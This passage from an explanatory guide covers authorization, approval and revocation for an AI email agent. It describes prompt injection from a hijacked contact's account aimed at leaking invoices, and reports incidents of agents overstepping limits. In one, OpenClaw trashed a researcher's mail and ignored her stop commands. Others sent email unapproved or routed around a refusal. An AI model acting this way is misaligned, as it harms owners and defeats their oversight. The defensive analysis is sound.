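Priya, a client in Maya's contacts, writes, "Can we meet on Thursday?" The agent offers her three o'clock. The reply goes only to Priya, has no attachment and is the third of the day, so the program sends it.

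Later, an attacker breaks into Priya's account and writes to Maya from it. The attacker asks for a meeting and also tells the agent to send last month's invoices to an outside address. The agent is fooled and prepares the email, but the program blocks it because it has the wrong recipient and contains attachments.

The next week, the real Priya asks for another meeting and adds, "Please copy in Tom, who keeps my diary." The agent writes a reply to both of them that Maya would have wanted to go out, but the program blocks it because Tom didn't send the original message.

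Maya could let the agent reply to anyone a contact mentions, but then the person who broke into Priya's account could have mentioned himself. She could add Tom to a list, but that solves the problem only for Tom. More seriously, the rule about contacts also shuts out new clients, so Maya has to watch for their messages herself.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of these controls should measure wrong refusals and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. This seems essential, since a program that refused every request would stop every attack.

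The same rule about contacts also gives Maya important protection by stopping the agent from reading a password-reset link from the travel site, unless she has saved the site's address as a contact. Gmail's own scopes can't make this exception. The checking program still has access to the whole mailbox, so Maya has to trust that program instead of the agent. But the program is much easier to trust, because it follows a dozen lines of rules and doesn't take instructions from the mail it handles.

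Progent's basic rules check the arguments of one call, which is not enough to enforce the daily limit. The program also has to keep a record of what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that do this, including Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of each session and a budget.

### Permission to read and permission to disclose

The policy would wrongly allow one reply. The person in Priya's account might ask the agent to mention Maya's latest invoice total when it offers a time. If Maya's accountant is in her contacts, the agent can read the invoices. It could then put the total in an ordinary reply with one recipient and no attachment, which would meet every condition.

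Zhou and Zhang state that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. Methods called information-flow control enforce this principle by labeling each piece of data with the people who may receive it. Anything made from several pieces may go only to people who appear on all the labels. If Maya's free hours may go only to Priya, and her invoices only to her accountant, then a reply that uses both may go to neither of them. The program would refuse to send it to Priya even if it looked harmless.

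This works well when software can track which data went into a result, but that is hard with a language model. After the model has read 50 of Maya's emails, any sentence it writes might draw on any of them. If the program is designed for the worst case, it has to treat every reply as containing information from all the emails, and soon the agent can write only to Maya.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, deals with this by dividing the work between two models. One plans the steps from the user's request alone. The other reads the untrusted material but can't change the plan, and software tracks where each value goes. Shi and colleagues point out that this design requires changes inside the agent and makes it less useful for ordinary tasks. FIDES, a related system, depends on somebody labelling the sources of data beforehand, which Maya is unlikely to do for ten years of mail.

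A simpler approach would suit Maya better. The checking program could start a fresh run of the agent for each reply and give it only Priya's message and the hours when Maya is free. The agent couldn't disclose any invoices because it would never have seen them. It would also lack the context in her old mail, but keeping the invoices out of reach might be worth that loss.

### When the plan is unknown or the policy is wrong

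An agent often learns what a task requires only after it has started. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. Until the agent opens the email, nobody knows that the list involves reading recent mail and posting a summary to Slack. A policy that covered every possible list would be far too broad, and one that allowed only opening the email would block the rest of the task.

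So the agent's permissions have to grow during the task, but an attacker also wants them to grow, and the legitimate request and the attacker's can arrive in the same email. Ibrahim and Li add that agents can come up with actions that no scope listed in advance, while the contents of an ordinary token are fixed once a server issues it. The systems here mostly handle unexpected needs by asking the owner. When Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Even 18% would be a nuisance for someone who hoped to delegate her mail, though real users, unlike simulated ones, might get annoyed and change their habits.

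The model that writes the policy can also get it wrong from the start. PAuth reduces this risk by having the service's model read only the task and descriptions of the available tools. But Maya might paste a client's message containing hidden instructions into her request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could lead such a system to authorize more than the user intended. PAuth assumes that she reviews every task carefully before she submits it, which is hard to do when she has just pasted in three pages.

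MiniScope has a related weakness. It calculates the necessary permissions exactly, but it bases them on a plan that comes from the agent. If a hostile email has already changed the plan, MiniScope will find the smallest set of permissions for doing what the attacker wants. The user then has to notice that something is wrong, and she will see a difference only if the attacker needs a permission the agent doesn't already have.

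A fixed policy such as Maya's avoids both problems because no model writes it and no email can change it. It can stay fixed because answering requests to meet is nearly the same job every time. A fixed policy wouldn't work for an assistant that handles whatever tasks come up.

### What Maya can get today

PAuth, MiniScope, Progent, ceLLMate and SUDP all come from research, and none appears to be part of a consumer mail service or travel site. PAuth and ceLLMate would be the most useful for the hotel booking, but they need either the site's cooperation or someone to keep up with its changes.

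Rules on individual calls are closest to ordinary use. Amazon sells companies a service for running agents, AgentCore, that checks them against rules written in a policy language called Cedar. According to Sharma and colleagues, AgentCore can produce those rules from plain English. Progent works with several popular frameworks for building agents, and one version can be placed between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent's code. Maya could try that version if she ran the agent herself and were comfortable with the setup.

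Many developers start without such checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. By default, these frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent has, but don't check the details of each call against what the user authorized. Developers can add that check, so finished products may include it.

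Maya can't tell from the outside whether her agent's maker has added this safeguard. If the company promises that its agent writes only to people who wrote first, she should ask whether a program outside the model enforces this or the model is only instructed to do it. A hostile email might get the model to ignore its instructions, but the program would still check the recipient.

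## Approving, stopping and cutting off the agent

An agent can lose an instruction without anyone attacking it. In February 2026, an agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had told it to ask first, and she told it to stop while it was deleting them, but it did neither.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers and direct through a chat app. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told it to check her inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to." It had done this well on what she called her "toy inbox", for weeks according to TechBriefly. Then she gave it her much larger real inbox.

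A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation exceeds that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. According to OpenClaw's documentation, details can get lost this way. In Yue's case, the summary left out her instruction to wait, and the agent went ahead with the clean-up.

Her screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm. She wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, then told it to stop, and at 6:03 wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to find the remaining old mail and clear it. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it.

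The loss may not have been permanent. Yue and most of the press wrote that the agent deleted the mail, but one of its commands was to "trash" everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of mail to keep. If that command only moved the mail to the trash, she may have had 30 days to restore it.

Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". It was an easy mistake to make, because the weeks of success were real evidence that the agent understood her instruction. But the small inbox had never filled the agent's memory, so those weeks didn't test whether it would retain the instruction during a long job. Maya will have the same gap in her evidence if she tries her agent on 50 newsletters before running it on 10 years of mail.

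Yue's request to wait was only an instruction to the model. A check outside the model would have held back each command until she clicked a button, regardless of what the model had forgotten. Yan (2026) uses Yue's case to make this point in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

After the incident, OpenClaw wrote that it had violated her instructions, and it saved a new rule to its memory forbidding bulk email operations without her approval. The new rule may last longer than the old one, but it still works only if the model follows it.

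An owner can stop the agent by closing the program or withdrawing its credential, whether or not the model follows a chat message telling it to stop. If Maya's agent uses an OAuth grant, she can revoke the grant from her phone through her Google account, even if the agent is running on a computer at home. Revocation may not take full effect immediately. She should find the setting and try it once before giving the agent a large job.

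### Where the approval sits

Maya's approval could be required in the agent, in the connector, or in the mail service.

The agent is the weakest place to require approval, because there the requirement is only an instruction to the model. The connector, the software that turns the model's request into a call to Gmail, can show Maya the message and wait for her answer. The model can't skip this step unless it has another way to reach her mail, such as a browser in which she is logged in.

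Connectors also need a way to identify which calls to hold back. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools by consequence, such as spending or deleting. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a whole category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. Passing doubtful cases to the user lowered this to 11%. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A connector maker that supports only Gmail can avoid the problem by listing the risky calls by hand.

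Approval in the mail service would cover every connector. Gmail would hold an agent's message until Maya released it, even if the agent's maker had made a mistake or a thief had stolen the token. According to Mynavi News, Google's November changes to Workspace include advance approval for sending mail and sharing files, though perhaps not in personal accounts. Such approval couldn't help with an agent in Maya's own browser, because Gmail would treat both the message and its approval as hers.

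Maya's bank may provide a similar check for payments. Some banks ask the customer to confirm an online purchase on her phone, which an agent with only her travel-site session can't do. But a purchase with a saved card sometimes goes through without this step, so Maya shouldn't rely on the check until she has seen it work on that site.

### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

If Maya had to approve everything, she might as well do the work herself. A reasonable way to choose is to ask what she could still do about a mistake the next morning:

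| What the agent does | Can Maya undo it? | When to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a message | No, if someone keeps a copy | When she grants access |
| Labels or archives a message | Yes, if she can find it | Afterwards, by spot checks |
| Moves mail to the trash | Yes, for 30 days | Beforehand, for large batches |
| Creates a filter | She can delete the filter, but perhaps not recover the mail it trashed | Beforehand, every time |
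| Sends, answers or forwards a message | No | Beforehand, every time |
| Deletes mail permanently | No | Never, by withholding the permission |
| Books a room | Depends on the cancellation terms | Beforehand, with the price and terms in view |

The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) gives a mild example of the fifth row. Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor who was testing the assistant Instinct, said it sent an "innocuous" email for her without checking first. She disconnected her mail anyway. The article rightly argues that sending isn't recoverable. It also argues that reading is, which understates the risk, because disconnecting an agent doesn't erase what it has already copied.

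The number of items also matters. Maya can easily restore one newsletter from the trash. Restoring 200 messages is harder if the trash also holds 300 that she meant to throw away and nothing marks which ones the agent moved. A connector could require approval only for batches of more than, say, 20 messages.

### Claude's approval settings for Gmail

In August 2026, Anthropic's assistant Claude became able to send email through Gmail. Schoon reports in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* that users could choose whether Claude needed their approval, and that it asked by default. Anthropic's software handles the approval, and Gmail will accept any message that Claude's connector passes on.

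On 22 October, Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* says that outside Auto mode, Claude still asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards emails. In Auto mode, Claude can do these things without asking unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

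So if Maya connected her mailbox in August and liked approving messages herself, she might find in November that a new session doesn't prompt her. To keep approving them, she has to choose Manual mode, or set the tool's permission to "Always ask" where that option exists. Anthropic offers similar modes for its agent in the Chrome browser, and a third, Skip, in which neither the user nor an automated check reviews the actions.

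The tools a connector includes matter as much as when it asks for approval. Anthropic's *Gmail* page lists a tool for deleting a label but none called "delete_message", and Anthropic's support page mentions the trash only for files in Google Drive. Panaversity's *Granting Email Access* describes another Gmail connector with 19 tools, including one that permanently removes an email and one that deletes mail in bulk. An agent that lost its instructions, as Yue's did, could do much more harm with the second connector.

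Some tools on Claude's list can still do harm. They include tools for marking messages as spam, which Gmail also deletes after 30 days, and for creating filters. Maya should read a request to create a filter as carefully as a request to send a message, because filters keep working after the agent loses access.

### How well people review requests

Approval helps only if the owner reads what she approves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about its tool for programmers, reports the largest test of this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with an agent that asked permission for its commands. Partway through each session, the command in one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's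 automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than someone deciding about her own files. But even if people were three times as careful with their own property, they would still miss more than half.

A smaller experiment comes closer to Maya's situation. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve or reject every action, and still approved 40% of the excessive ones. The rate varied widely by action. Of 34 people, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.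 This suggests that they weren't approving everything by reflex. The agent's extra errands often looked useful, and some participants may have decided that they wanted them.

Another group, whose members first wrote their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, did worse. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive requests that reached them. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan later added participants to this one alone. Still, people who haven't decided seem to be drawn to "ask", which postpones the decision until they are busy. Maya would do better to choose "never" for anything she can already rule out, such as letting the agent read her bank statements.

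The other evidence comes mostly from programmers and supports the same conclusion. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), reviewers' approval rate for code written by agents rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews, while approval of code written by people fell. Some of the increase could be trust that the agents had earned, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

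Many people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user let actions through automatically. In 31, the request was too uninformative to judge, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request that reads "send_message: allow?" has the same fault. Maya needs to see the recipient, the full text and any attachments.

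Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on another way, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If Maya refuses to let her agent email a client, it might put the same text in a calendar invitation. She should tell it why she refused, and the connector should hold back invitations as well as emails.

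People seem to review a whole plan more carefully than individual requests. Anthropic reports that users of its programming tool approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Plans may be wrong more often or invite more differences of taste, but a plan is also easier to understand than the thirtieth command in a row. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they already supervised agents partly by planning with them.

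Yue was right to ask for suggestions first. For Maya, the agent could list the senders it classifies as newsletters, with the number of messages from each, and she could remove the two that are clients. The connector would then have to limit the agent to the approved list.

None of this evidence shows whether Maya should let an automated check approve her replies. Anthropic says its figures are specific to its programming tool. Any reviewer can see that a command that wipes a database is dangerous, but an automated check may approve "Thursday at three works for her" because it doesn't know, as Maya does, that she will be at the dentist. If she gets a few meeting requests a week, she will see too few prompts to stop paying attention to them, so it makes sense for her to approve those replies herself and leave the filing to spot checks.

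### Cutting off each kind of access

If the agent is doing something wrong, Maya should withdraw its access before looking for the cause. How she withdraws it depends on what access she gave the agent.

Maya can disconnect an OAuth grant in the agent's own settings, where Claude, for instance, has a "Disconnect" button. She can also find the agent in the list of connections in her Google account and choose "Delete all connections". The second way is more certain, because Google will then refuse the token even if the agent's maker has kept it. Doing both is worthwhile, so that the agent doesn't keep trying to connect. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says users can also revoke its access to Google by starting a conversation with the agent. After what happened to Yue, Maya would be wise to use the settings instead.

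A browser session needs more care, because closing the window usually doesn't end the session on the website, and the agent's cookie may still work. If the agent has been using Maya's own browser, she should log out of the travel site there. If it uses a browser in a data centre, she should look in her account settings for a list of devices or a button that signs her out everywhere. Google has a device list, but many smaller sites don't. On those sites, changing the password often ends other sessions, though some sites leave them running until they expire.

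To remove a delegate, Maya opens "Accounts and Import" in Gmail's settings and clicks "Delete" next to the delegate's address. Google gives these instructions only for a computer, so this may be hard to do from a train. Google warns that a delegate can still get in after the owner's password expires, and tells owners to reset the password or remove the delegate. Removing the delegate is surer, because the delegate signs in with its own password.

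If Maya shared her password, she has to change it, preferably on a device the agent has never used. Then she should sign out all other devices and change the password on any other site where she used the old one. She should also check that the recovery address and phone number are still hers, because somebody else could use theirs to reset the new password.

An agent with its own mailbox is the easiest to cut off, though Maya should remember to stop sharing her calendar with it too.

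### What remains after the access ends

Revoking a credential prevents new requests but doesn't undo what earlier ones did. The agent's filters and vacation replies stay on, and a hotel booking stands until someone cancels it, so Maya has to check for these by hand. If the agent could read password-reset links, she should also look for resets she didn't request, since an attacker might already have a separate way into another account.

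An account's owner can't check other companies' servers for copies of her mail. In August 2026, Claire Vo, who founded an AI product company, complained that the agent Instinct had sent her a summary of her inbox three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account. By her account, the agent told her it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches.

In AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026), the last email in Instinct's store reportedly dated from before she disconnected it, and nobody has confirmed that the agent could still get into her Gmail afterwards. Google may therefore have cut it off as it should have. The AI Downside reports that another tester, Peter Yang, said Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records until its team added a tool for this after public complaints. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the concerns seriously.

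Instinct's privacy policy, revised five days after Vo's incident, treats ending access and deleting data as separate steps. Users can revoke Instinct's access to Google Workspace and request deletion of the data it collected, or delete that data by deleting their Instinct account. The policy also says that Instinct doesn't train AI models on data it receives from Google. That usefully limits the terms of service, which, according to The AI Downside, claim a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to users' material.

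Separate steps for disconnecting an account and deleting its data aren't unusual. Anthropic keeps the mail that Claude retrieves for as long as it keeps the chat, so removing the mail requires deleting the chat, not just disconnecting Gmail. Maya should therefore disconnect the agent at Google, then delete its chats and stored data, and close her account with its maker if she doesn't plan to return. She still has to trust the company to delete the data. Vo learned about the stored copies only because the agent used them in a summary, and Maya would get no such clue from a company that kept copies without revealing it.

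### Finding out what the agent did

The best evidence is often in the account. Maya can look through her sent mail, trash, spam, filters and calendar, and compare them with what she asked for. This takes a few minutes a week, but she can easily look in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but when the code contained a hidden defect, they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed it. They were about as confident when they missed defects as they were on the other tasks.

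Maya could make the same mistake by opening her "Newsletters" label, seeing forty newsletters and concluding that nothing is wrong. A client's message misfiled there would hurt her, so she should search the label for messages from people in her contacts. The agent's sent replies won't show which meeting requests it overlooked, so she also has to look for unanswered messages.

The agent's history can fill in some of what the mailbox doesn't show, such as which messages it read. Claude's answers link to the emails they draw on. A list of commands recorded by the software is better evidence than the agent's explanation, because a model writes the explanation afterwards and may get it wrong. Yue's screenshot is informative because it shows the commands themselves. If Maya's agent condenses its history, its account of a long job may also leave things out. She should check whether the agent keeps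 a full record she can download, and save that record before she deletes the chats.

Ahmed reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, responded to Yue's case by calling for an audit of the whole "agent train" to show what went wrong and who was responsible. No consumer account offers anything close to this. Gmail's list of recent activity doesn't show which messages someone opened. Even a complete list of actions wouldn't show why the agent took them. If the agent sent an invoice to a stranger, the entry would look the same whether Maya had asked for it, the agent had misunderstood her, or an email had tricked it. To find out which, she would have to compare the time of the entry with her instructions and the messages the agent had just read.

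Sometimes the owner can't tell from the log who acted. A token that names the agent would solve this problem, but an agent in Maya's browser uses her session. Suppose she finds a reply to a client, sent at 11 in the morning while she and the agent were both working in that browser. Gmail has a single entry for both of them. If the agent's history includes the message, she knows the agent sent it. If it doesn't, she may have written the reply herself and forgotten, the history may be incomplete, or somebody else may have gained access to her session. Unless she can rule out the last possibility, she should sign out everywhere, change her password, and ask the client what else he received.
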